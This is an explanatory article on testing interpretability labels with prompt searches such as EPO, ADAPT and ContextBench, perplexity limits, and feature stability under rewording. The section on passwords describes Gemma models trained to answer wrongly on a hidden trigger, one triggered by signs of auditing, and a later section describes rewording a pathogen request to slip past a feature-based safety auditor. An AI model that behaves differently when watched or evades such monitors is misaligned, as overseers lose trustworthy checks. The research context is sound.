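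2. Run the model on all 256 children and record their activation and cross-entropy.
3. For each of the eight weights, keep the child with the highest $L_\lambda$. The same child may win several places.
4. Every 30 rounds, pick a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that does best at that weight, and rebuild the population from it.

Step 4 includes restarts because a search that swaps one token at a time gets stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing one makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never replaces the other. A run of 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card and tries about 77,000 prompts.

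The result is a frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency. For a neuron in layer 12, the most fluent prompt on the frontier was "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 4.61 and a perplexity of 57. The least fluent was "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 6.78 and a perplexity of about 14,600. Between the two, activation rose by less than 50% while perplexity rose about 250-fold. All seven prompts on this frontier end with "not", "escaped", "entirely" and "un", though two put "entirely" before "escaped". The words before the ending vary much more.

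A weighted sum can miss parts of the frontier. Suppose three prompts have cross-entropies of 3, 5 and 7 and activations of 2, 4 and 10. The middle prompt is on the frontier, but it scores higher than the first only if $\lambda$ is below 1 and higher than the third only if $\lambda$ is above 3, so no value of $\lambda$ selects it. Even if that prompt could lead to a readable counterexample, EPO would discard it after generating it and continue from other prompts.

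### Fourteen prompts for one neuron

The neuron is number 5 in layer 10 (L10.N5). Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 overall, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A single run could therefore wrongly suggest that fluent text does not activate the neuron.

The authors published 14 prompts that activate the neuron strongly. The decisive phrase usually comes at the end:

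| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| ex. if | 3.49 | 6.29 |
| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| (eg | 4.95 | 5.93 |
| (i.e | 4.95 | 5.37 |
| (so if | 4.95 | 6.52 |
| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| example fo ple, | 6.96 | 8.45 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
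| example, | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The first of these reads in full "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", which a person could have written. The prompt with the highest activation is "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,". The neuron also responded strongly to "exmaple", a typo that would take a long time to find by scanning ordinary text, and to stacked phrases such as "ie for example".

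Thompson and colleagues take the stacked phrases as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases separately and adds up the results. In their online summary, they point out that "example f.ie." activates it more than "f.ex." or "i.e" does, although the model has probably never seen that phrase. This would be a discovery about the mechanism, but the published prompts are weak evidence for it because they differ in everything else too. Two of them end in "so for example" but have activations of 7.34 and 10.13, a gap of 2.8 that comes from the earlier part of the prompt. The activation for the stacked "example f.ie." is only 0.09 above the lower of these. To show that stacking matters, one would have to swap the phrases in and out of the same sentence.

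The search reached activations that ordinary text did not. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimized prompts scored 1 to 1.5 units higher than the 64 strongest passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile, the model's training corpus.

### Testing the label

Because EPO maximizes the activation, it can test whether this neuron fires only on phrases that introduce examples, but not whether it fires on all such phrases. "For instance" and "such as" don't appear among the 14 prompts. Perhaps the neuron doesn't respond to them, or perhaps the search found stronger phrases first. A search that minimized the activation over sentences containing "for instance" could distinguish between these explanations.

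Whether the neuron fires on "nothing else" depends first on what counts as firing. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero in their tests of neuron labels. By that standard, the claim is false for the set of all token sequences, because Thompson and colleagues report that many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to 5. They don't print those prompts or give their cross-entropies. It would be surprising if none of them were readable, so the claim is probably also false for readable text, but we can only guess whether it is false for corpus text.

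The search probably found the unrelated prompts because it is imperfect. Different runs got stuck in different places, which the authors say gives their results some variety. A search that always reached the maximum would have returned example phrases every time and missed the neuron's other triggers.

If only activations above 5 count as firing, the neuron fires almost always because of phrases related to examples, according to the paper. A claim that allows no exceptions is therefore doubtful across all token sequences, although all 14 published prompts fit the broad label. Even the unreadable prompt "Thedate*KKril%). example," fits, because it contains the word "example". The misspellings fit too, but they would refute the narrower claim that the neuron responds to one particular token.

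The prompt ending in "(i.e" has an activation of 5.37. Since "i.e." means "that is" and introduces a restatement, not an example, the claim as worded is false on readable text if this prompt counts as readable. Its cross-entropy is 4.95, so it passes a limit of 5 or 6 but not one of 4.8, which is one standard deviation above the average for the Pile. With the limit at 4.8, the four remaining prompts all contain some form of the word "example" or its abbreviation, so they don't refute the claim. Raising the firing threshold from 5 to 5.5 has the same effect.

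One can also defend the claim by broadening its wording. Thompson and colleagues use the label "example-related phrases", which is broad enough to include "so if" and "i.e.", and many people write "i.e." when they mean "e.g." The broader label probably describes the neuron better, but it is harder to refute because it rules out less.

The version about corpus text should be tested by counting cases in the corpus, not by a search. Technical writing often uses "i.e.", so the same counterexample very likely occurs in the Pile, and a researcher could run the model on passages that contain it and count how often the activation exceeds 5. The count would hold only for that corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in another language model for which the sentences that activated it most strongly suggested one meaning in Quora questions, another in Wikipedia text and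 a third in books. The paper attributes this partly to each corpus covering only a narrow range of possible English.

Some neurons don't fit a simple label at any activation threshold. Even the highest activations of neuron 1000 in layer 3 of Pythia-12B came from a mixture of numbered list items, the word "depending", and words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem". Thompson and colleagues concluded that the prompts gave little evidence about the neuron's function.

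### Where the limit of 6 comes from

Thompson and colleagues set their limit for ordinary text at a cross-entropy of 6, about two standard deviations above the mean for 12-token slices of the Pile. If the values for those slices follow a bell curve, the limit excludes about 2% of real text slices. They exempted corpus text from the limit because it is within the distribution by definition. The exemption matters in an experiment where they chose 50 random directions in the model's activations at each of seven layers and looked for the prompts that came closest to each. Without a limit, EPO beat the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile. With the limit applied only to EPO, the corpus came out slightly ahead. But 100 million tokens make about 8 million slices, and some 150,000 of these would have exceeded the limit, which may explain part of the corpus's lead.

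The paper also uses more than one limit. The summary of the 60 runs uses 5, and an overview of six other neurons uses a perplexity of 100, which is a cross-entropy of 4.6. The authors published the full frontiers for those six neurons, so one can work out the highest activation under each limit:

| Layer of the neuron | Below 4.6 | Below 5 | Below 6 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 3.93 | 6.71 |
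| 7 | 0.22 | 1.98 | 2.54 | 3.41 |
| 12 | 4.95 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 6.78 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.62 |
| 22 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 4.84 | 5.41 |
| 27 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 4.59 |

The choice hardly matters for the neuron in layer 17, but for the one in layer 7 it determines whether the neuron seems to respond to fluent text at all. The prompt "The reason why Dadaab was created, and the" has a perplexity of 41 and an activation of 0.22. Changing the ending to "created initially — the" raises the perplexity to 112 and the activation to 1.98, though the two prompts read about equally naturally. Each row comes from a single run, so repeating the search would change the exact numbers.

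### Length and scoring model

A limit for 12 tokens applies to very short text, where perplexity is least reliable. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) scored 2,786 texts from well-rated Wikipedia articles with a version of GPT-2. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values stabilized only above 100 tokens. The sentence "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" had a perplexity of 188, or 5.2 nats. When it followed another sentence about Nero, the two together had a perplexity of 61, or 4.1 nats. A limit of 5 nats would therefore reject the sentence alone but accept the longer passage. Removing just the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

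For long texts, the same limit would be nearly useless. In *Look It Up* (2026), which concerns hidden watermarks in machine-written text, ordinary 200-token outputs had a median perplexity of 4.2, or 1.4 nats. A watermark designed to push the text away from the most likely words raised the median only to 9.6, or 2.3 nats. The paper reports these figures because they are customary in its field, but warns that they measure quality poorly.

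An upper limit on perplexity also doesn't prevent repetition. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each text 12 more times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) disregards its own perplexity results for this reason. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make the model predict a chosen word, such as "dog", the search often produced prompts that just repeated the word, so they banned it from the prompt.

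Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B to score the prompts as well as to supply the neuron, so the scores that determined which inputs counted as natural came from the model under test. They observed that larger scoring models lead to prompts that people find easier to understand. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) offer a likely reason in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, which compares Pythia models of eight sizes with people's ratings of 1,450 sentences. Rare words lowered every model's scores more than they lowered people's ratings, but the effect was smaller for larger models because they are better at predicting a rare word from its context. One of the 14 prompts for L10.N5 begins with "immunohistochemical staining" and barely passes a limit of 5, so it might well have failed with a smaller scoring model.

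Pythia was trained without a token that marks the start of a text, so it has no basis for predicting the first token, and Tjuatja and colleagues leave the first token out of the score. If EPO's penalty also skips it, the search can put any token there without affecting the penalty. This may be why so many of EPO's fluent prompts begin with a fragment, as in "BURG Code and SA 2000-01:9, a" or "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a".

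A better scoring model would not make the limit exact. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and tested how well a model's probabilities separate them. They tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B with five scoring formulas, including the per-token average that EPO uses. At best, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to the fact that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its content as well as on its grammar. For example, GPT-2 assigns "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge" because people seldom mention several moons. When the two sentences had nearly the same meaning, the models assigned the grammatical one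 a higher probability about 80% of the time.

This suggests a more useful check than an absolute limit, which is to rewrite a suspicious prompt by hand as a well-written sentence with the same meaning and see whether the neuron still fires. If L10.N5 fires on "(i.e" in a well-written sentence about primers, there is no need to argue about the 4.95 figure.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compute perplexity without a neural network, from how often short token sequences occur in a large collection of text.

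### Choosing the limits after the search

Any of these limits is defensible if a researcher fixes it before reading the prompts. Choosing one afterward is harder to defend, because several reasonable values give different answers. For L10.N5, the literal claim survives with a limit of 4.8 but is refuted with a limit of 5. The window of 3 to 9 nats that Graham and colleagues later adopted would admit 13 of the 14 prompts if applied to these scores.

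The activation threshold has the same problem. Thompson and colleagues saw that the unrelated prompts in their runs reached activations of only about 5, and described the neuron's behavior above that value. This is fair as a description, but using it to test the claim "above 5, the neuron responds only to example-related phrases" is circular, since the same prompts supplied the threshold and the evidence. They could have set the threshold on 30 of their 60 runs and checked it on the other 30.

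The limit on cross-entropy could come from the inputs the claim is about. A reply below Thompson and colleagues' online summary describes a chatbot whose operators know that 99.99% of user queries have a cross-entropy below some value and block everything above it. A claim about how a neuron behaves in that chatbot doesn't have to cover the blocked prompts, because they never reach the model.

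## Sparse autoencoder features: search with and without a fluency limit

Labels for sparse autoencoder features are usually based on text from a corpus. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, a language model writes each label after reading the passages that activate the feature most. The label may miss kinds of text that are rare in the corpus. Two studies used prompt searches to find strongly activating text not represented in the passages used for labeling. ContextBench (Graham and colleagues, released in 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026) accepts only prompts within a fluency window. Cardoso and colleagues, who developed the search method ADAPT, ranked prompts by activation alone and found that a fluency penalty hindered the search.

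### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A label is too narrow if the feature also fires on text the label doesn't describe, and too broad if the feature fails to fire on some text the label does describe. A label can have both faults, as in Huang and colleagues' example of a neuron labeled "days of the week" that failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

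Many tests can detect only one of these faults. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires on pets, and a test set with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" describes every picture that activates the neuron, so a test that looks only at strongly activating inputs gives it a perfect score. If a test instead uses only pictures that fit the label, "dog" gets a perfect score, because both dogs activate the neuron.

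As with the "example" neuron, a search that maximizes activation can show that a label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. Showing that it is too broad requires writing text that fits the label and checking whether the feature fires.

### ContextBench: rewriting prompts to keep them fluent

Graham and colleagues chose 205 features from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some respond to a single word or punctuation mark, others to a topic, a programming language or a mood that runs through a whole passage. The researchers looked for interesting features and left out those that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, so we can't use their results to estimate how often labels fail in general.

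They ran EPO, the fluency-penalized search of Thompson and colleagues, three times for each feature, starting from random web text and using 36-token prompts. They then discarded every prompt outside the 3 to 9 nat window and compared the highest remaining activations.

They also built two variants of EPO in which a language model sometimes changes many words at once, because single-token swaps can get stuck.

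Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o looks for what the best ones have in common and writes new prompts, some of them close paraphrases and others based on different guesses about what activates the feature. These join the population, and the search continues. GPT-4o receives neither the feature's label nor any corpus examples at this stage, so it can't repeat them.

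EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked words anywhere in a text from the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the search freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, then freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%. In a 36-token prompt, it freezes 9 tokens for their activations and about 7 more at random, and LLaDA rewrites the other 20 or so. The randomly frozen tokens help preserve the sentence's grammar.

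Within the window, standard EPO reached a higher activation than unpenalized token-swap search on 92.4% of features. It beat the strongest corpus examples on 95.1% of features according to the main results, or 95.9% according to the appendix. The appendix figure fits better with the 4.1% of features on which standard EPO lost. The two variants improved on standard EPO modestly: EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60% of features and lost on 37%, while EPO-Assist beat it on 57% and lost on 38%.

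The detailed results cover only the 102 features from Gemma. Comparing the methods on a feature also requires a prompt within the window from each, and unpenalized search had one for only 80 features, so the 92.4% is based on at most 80 features.

As another baseline, Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o each feature's Neuronpedia label and strongest corpus examples and asked it to write text that would activate the feature. GPT-4o's text activated the feature more strongly than the corpus examples did for only 17.3% of features.

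### How the window affects the ranking

The share of prompts removed by the window differed greatly between methods. In the table, an activation of 1 is meant to equal that of the strongest corpus example.

| Method | Prompts within the window | Features with at least one | Average activation within the window | Average activation of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 754 of 838 | 101 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
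| EPO-Assist | 811 of 948 | 101 | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 831 of 968 | 101 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Unpenalized search | 124 of 306 | 80 | 2.11 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o with the label | 261 of 612 | 75 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Corpus examples | 803 of 1,011 | 99 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The scale is flawed, since one corpus example scored 35 on it, and a few oddly scaled features may distort the averages. The win rates are more reliable because they compare methods on the same feature.

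The window removed about 60% of the prompts from unpenalized search, leaving 22 of the 102 features with no prompts from that search. But it also removed a fifth of the corpus examples and more than half of GPT-4o's prompts. GPT-4o was told to write fluent sentences, so many of its prompts probably fell below the lower limit because they were too predictable. A claim about text that people write should also cover predictable sentences, and this window would exclude counterexamples among them.

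The window can't be the whole reason for EPO's lead, because EPO also has the higher average without it. The number of attempts may be another reason, since the method that returned more prompts did better in both of the experiments described here. In the first, EPO kept eight prompts at a time and returned 838 in total, while unpenalized search kept one and returned 306. In the second, the researchers targeted the average activation over all tokens of a prompt instead of the highest. Unpenalized search then returned 2,391 prompts to EPO's 1,196 and beat EPO on 68.4% of features within the same window.

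Another part of the benchmark isolates the effect of the window better. The task was to rewrite a sentence in a story so that the model predicts a different next word. On average, EPO-Assist shifted the prediction more with GPT-4o as its helper than with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But the sentences were more predictable with GPT-4o-mini (an average cross-entropy of 5.4, compared with 8.5 for GPT-4o), so more of them fell within the window. When only sentences within the window counted, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the time.

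### ADAPT: starting from the model's own predictions

Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B: unpenalized token-swap search, EPO, a beam search that builds a prompt from left to right without gradients, and their own method, ADAPT. They scored each method by the highest activation it reached, no matter how strange the prompt was.

ADAPT begins with a modified beam search:

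1. Start from thousands of one-token prompts, in three separate groups.
2. Lengthen each prompt by one token, sampled from the model's own predictions, and try 32 versions.
3. Measure the activation of every version and keep the best 30 in each group.
4. Repeat until the prompts have about ten tokens, and remember the best prompts of any length.

An ordinary beam search adds tokens only at the end. ADAPT measures activation at the last token, so for a feature that fires only on the word "foo", each new last token would have to be "foo" again, and an ordinary search would tend to produce "foo foo foo". ADAPT can also insert tokens in the middle, which improves the context before the final "foo".

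ADAPT then improves the best prompts for 25 rounds. In each round, it chooses at random between token swaps based on the gradient and swaps based on the model's predictions. It reserves places for each group so that the population doesn't fill up with near-copies of one prompt. Starting from likely text seems to help. When the researchers ran token-swap search from a prompt sampled from a model and from a prompt of random tokens, the sampled prompt led to higher activations in 62% of cases.

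The fluency penalty grows during these rounds. Its weight in round $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{mid})}}$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest weight, here 3, $t_{mid}$ is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and $s$ controls how suddenly it rises. If $s$ is 0.5 and $t_{mid}$ is 12, the weight is 0.02 in round 2, 1.5 in round 12 and 2.98 in round 22. The search can therefore look for activation almost freely at first and pay for unpredictable text later. With a threshold of 5 nats, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 7 would lose 3 points in round 12.

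ADAPT reached higher activations than unpenalized search on 70.4% of features, higher than EPO on 78.6%, and higher than beam search on 84%. Unpenalized search beat EPO on 63.2% of features, the opposite of the result in ContextBench.

The two studies set up this comparison differently. Cardoso and colleagues let unpenalized search improve six independent prompts and counted the best. EPO also kept six, but each had a different penalty weight, and the prompts tended to become variations of one another. Cardoso and colleagues also gave no credit for fluency, although EPO uses part of its search to improve it. In ContextBench, unpenalized search had one prompt against EPO's eight, and most of its output didn't qualify. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

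### Whether fluent prompts reveal more

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in use, reveal more about the mechanism and show patterns that generalize better. The first argument is reasonable, at least for claims about the text people write. But the benchmark measures activation and cross-entropy, so it provides no evidence that fluent inputs reveal more about mechanisms.

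A fluency penalty might help by steering the search away from dead ends among jumbled tokens. To test this, Cardoso and colleagues added penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 to token-swap search on 50 features, most of them hard to activate. Larger penalties led to lower activations across the set. They note that this doesn't settle whether ADAPT's penalty helps, because it stays small until later in the search.

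A penalty might also make the prompts easier to interpret. For each of 60 features, three raters, one of them an author, saw an explanation and the feature's strongest corpus examples, then rated three prompts from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). For unpenalized search, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645. Adding a penalty of 1 hardly changed the ratings, while ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ones.

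A correlation of 0.645 means that activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Part of the correlation may reflect differences between features. A feature that responds to a single common word is easy for a search to activate, and its pattern is easy for raters to recognize. The researchers also added ten features whose prompts had beaten the corpus, which may have strengthened the correlation.

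A high rating also doesn't require readable text. In a separate experiment that targeted two features at once, ADAPT produced the prompt "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the", which activates both a feature for Marvel films and a feature for magnets. The prompt is nonsense as a sentence, but "Stark magnet" makes both patterns easy to see.

The rating scale has a drawback for testing labels. Raters knew the explanation in advance and looked for the pattern it described, so a prompt that activated the feature through something entirely different should have received a 1, even though such a prompt would refute the explanation. The prompts most worth studying are therefore those with high activations and low ratings. There seem to have been few of these, since nearly all prompts that beat the corpus showed a recognizable pattern. This suggests that the explanations, which the researchers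 had written themselves for this test, were mostly right about what activates these features strongly. It does not show how often the features fail to activate on text that fits the explanations.

A researcher who wants to see what a feature responds to can probably leave out the fluency penalty, at least for features like these. If the claim is only about ordinary text, filtering the results of an unpenalized search may leave nothing to examine, as it did for 22 of the ContextBench features. The researcher then has to restrict the search itself. ADAPT's late penalty might be enough, but Cardoso and colleagues compared activations, not how many prompts fell within a given range of cross-entropy.

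### Refuting a label and correcting it

The strongest corpus examples for one ContextBench feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities. EPO-based searches found prompts that activated it even more strongly by mentioning famous people of the past. If such a prompt is readable, it refutes the claim that, in text people write, the feature fires only on recent celebrities. Raising the activation threshold would not make the claim true, because the prompts exceed any threshold that the corpus examples meet.

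A natural correction, "famous people", is a new claim that needs its own test. The feature may ignore famous chemists, or it may fire on any full name, famous or not. Testing this would require measuring the feature's activation on sentences about many well-known and unknown people. Maximizing the activation again would not answer these questions, because the search would return whichever names work best.

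For a second feature, Graham and colleagues found the Neuronpedia label misleading. EPO's prompts showed that the feature mostly fires on the digit 1, while text that GPT-4o wrote from the label activated it poorly. These results suggest that the label covered text that doesn't activate the feature well and missed a simple trigger that does. Confirming that the feature fires mostly on "1" requires counting how often it fires on "1" and how often on anything else in a corpus.

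The corpus examples that suggested the "recent celebrities" interpretation were real passages, but they came from one dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends using several datasets for this reason.

Other researchers test labels with ordinary sentences and no token-swap search. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 propose four labels for a feature, write a test text for each, read the measured activation and then revise the labels. It rejects a label that repeatedly fails. When an activation directly contradicts a label, SAGE marks the label as "refuted" but keeps it for the time being and writes another text to find out why the first one failed. This is sensible, since the first text may not have fit the label.

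One feature in Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". These counterexamples are ordinary English, so they are valid with or without a fluency limit. Text based on Neuronpedia's labels also often failed to activate the features in Gemma 2 2B. It activated them 75% of the time in layer 3, but only 28% to 36% of the time in layers 7, 11 and 23. Text based on SAGE's labels activated them 97% of the time in layer 3 and 56% to 80% of the time in the other layers. The test included only ten features per layer.

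Narrowing a label makes this test easier to pass. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B with a label about web development and programming. A sentence about an HTML template, which fits that label, gave an activation of zero, so the label was too broad. The replacement label describes the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart reached 135.5, far above the corpus maximum of 80.6. But the method trains its label writer to prefer labels whose best test sentence activates the feature most, so it could choose "Dart" even if the feature also fired on two other languages.

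Sometimes no better label exists because the feature itself is unreliable. To tell unreliable features from badly labelled ones, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model text that activates a feature, asked it for ten similar texts and counted how many activated the feature. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B that scored well on interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

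Human raters who didn't know where the texts came from judged that 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature were indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged the same of 83% of actual examples, so the failures were not simply due to poor imitation. For such a feature, the claim "fires on all text of this kind" is false, but "this kind" may still be the best short description. In that case, the counterexample shows a gap in the feature that changing the label would not close. Such gaps may be more common than these figures suggest, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that failed on shortened versions of their own examples.

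### A prompt that works through another meaning

In ContextBench's story task, the search may rewrite one sentence to change the model's next predicted word. In one story, economic experts find a young politician's healthcare plan to be "sound", and the goal is to make "rash" more likely. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" likely as a symptom, where one would expect a sentence about hasty preparation.

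Graham and colleagues call the sentence nonsensical and treat it as a shortcut that satisfies the objective without doing what they intended. They add that shortcuts can still be informative. A shortcut can show that a feature responds to a word even though its label names a concept.

The shingles sentence is a counterexample to the claim that the model predicts "rash" in this story only when the politician has acted hastily, if that claim covers text this odd. Whether it also refutes the claim that some feature responds only to reckless decisions depends on whether the feature fires on it. If the feature fires, that label is wrong, and "contexts that call for the word 'rash'" might be better. If it doesn't, the model reached the word another way and the label could still be right. The experiment measured only the predicted word, so it doesn't show whether the feature fired.

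As with the "(i.e" prompt, one could test whether the sentence's oddness matters by rewriting it by hand as "Many of his patients had shingles, with fever and headaches" and checking whether this version also raises the probability of "rash".

Most shortcuts were cruder. In a random sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word in eight, exploited a second meaning in one and used a conjunction to reverse the sense of a sentence in one. In another story, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm changed the likely next word from "secure" to "vulnerable". Graham and colleagues suggest banning the target word, which would remove the most common shortcut. The ban is fair only if the claim excludes prompts that already contain the word, because otherwise it would discard genuine counterexamples.

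### Passwords that the search missed

The benchmark also includes cases where an input that triggers the behavior is known to exist. Graham and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password: "flower" in one version, "blooming flower" in another and "lovely blooming flower" in the third. Given only the behavior, the search had to find text that made wrong answers more likely when placed before the question.

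EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, and unpenalized search recovered it in 2.5%. Neither method recovered the longer passwords in any case.

All three passwords are ordinary English, so the fluency penalty probably didn't stop the search from finding them, and removing it didn't help. The search changes one token at a time, and half a password doesn't improve the score. "Blooming" alone affects the answers no more than any other word, so the search would keep it only by chance before adding "flower". The secret strings in the small networks that had learned to reject near-misses were hard to find for the same reason. This search would not have disproved the false claim that no two-word phrase switches the second model to wrong answers.

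The search also returned misleading successes. One prompt beginning "Japanese women embody and project strength and" caused wrong answers, though it has no obvious connection to any password. Others confused the model by putting a new question in front of the original one. Someone who didn't know the password could easily have mistaken one of these prompts for the trigger.

The choice of what to maximize can matter more than fluency. In another model, the trigger was any system log suggesting that someone was auditing the model. Searching for prompts that maximized wrong answers never produced text resembling such a log. The researchers then used examples with and without the trigger to train a linear probe, a simple classifier of the model's activations, and searched for prompts that maximized the probe's output. Nearly all of these prompts caused wrong answers. But training the probe required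 examples of the trigger, which a researcher looking for an unknown counterexample doesn't have.

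## Synonym swaps and paraphrases: limits on how much of a sentence may change

The searches in ContextBench and ADAPT could produce text on any topic, as long as it activated the feature. An edit budget keeps a search close to one existing sentence. This helps test whether a feature represents a sentence's meaning, because such a feature should stay active when the sentence is paraphrased. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested published sparse autoencoders and transcoders from five model families for this kind of stability and found that many of the strongest features changed. But their figures come from a search that changed activation vectors rather than words, so they don't measure how much rewording a sentence changes its features.

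### Three sizes of edit

Ladner and Althoff call autoencoders and transcoders "replacement networks", because researchers read their features in place of the model's own computation. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a target word with many dictionary meanings in each, and looked at the features active on that word. Only the words before the target matter, because these models read from left to right. One of their illustrations is the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", with "culture" as the target. They used three levels of rewording:

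- **Minor:** one content word becomes a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. "Someone" might become "somebody".
- **Medium:** every content word before the target becomes a WordNet synonym.
- **Major:** a language model, Gemma 2 2B, rephrases the sentence but keeps the target word.

To compare the features before and after, they used the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number of different features in both together:

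$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If an edit changes the features a word activates from music, Paris, names and the past tense to music, Paris, names and food, the two sets share three of five distinct features, so $J$ is 0.6. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features. Two sets of 20 that share 10 features contain 30 distinct features, so $J$ is 0.33.

The table gives the overlap in the worst layer, where it was lowest, and the average over all layers.

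| Model | Replacement network | Worst layer: minor | Worst layer: medium | Worst layer: major | Average: minor | Average: medium | Average: major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
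| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The GPT-2 autoencoder was the least stable. An index of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means that about two did. The GPT-2 transcoder was the most stable at every level in its worst layer, so GPT-2 alone doesn't explain the autoencoder's result. Neither kind of replacement network was consistently more stable across the models.

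### Vectors that no sentence produces

The table seems to compare a sentence with its rewordings, but the procedure was less direct:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and its rewordings, and record the activation vector at the target word in one layer.
2. For each coordinate of the vector, note the lowest and highest value recorded. Together, these ranges define a box that contains all the recorded vectors.
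3. Search the box for a vector that shares as few top features as possible with the original. Each of 200 steps follows the gradient and then moves the vector back into the box if it has left.
4. Report the overlap between the features of the original vector and those of the vector found.

A box drawn around the vectors for a sentence and its rewordings also contains many vectors that none of those sentences produce. Suppose the original sentence produces the vector (0, 0), a rewording produces (1, 1), and a feature fires when the first number exceeds the second by more than 0.5. The feature fires on neither sentence, but it does fire at (1, 0), which is also in the box. GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates, so a box around two vectors that differ in all of them has $2^{768}$ corners, or about $10^{231}$, and only two of those come from the sentences.

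The paper's opening example has the same weakness. It presents a synonym swap as replacing features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, so that a safety auditor would let the request pass. According to the appendix, the search was for a vector that suppressed four biology-related features, and the resulting vector pushed all four out of the top eight. The features listed after the attack come from that vector, not from the sentence with "somebody".

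The overlaps in the table are therefore evidence about the boxes, and actual rewordings may preserve more features. Checking this would only require running the replacement network on the vectors of the reworded sentences, which step 1 already records.

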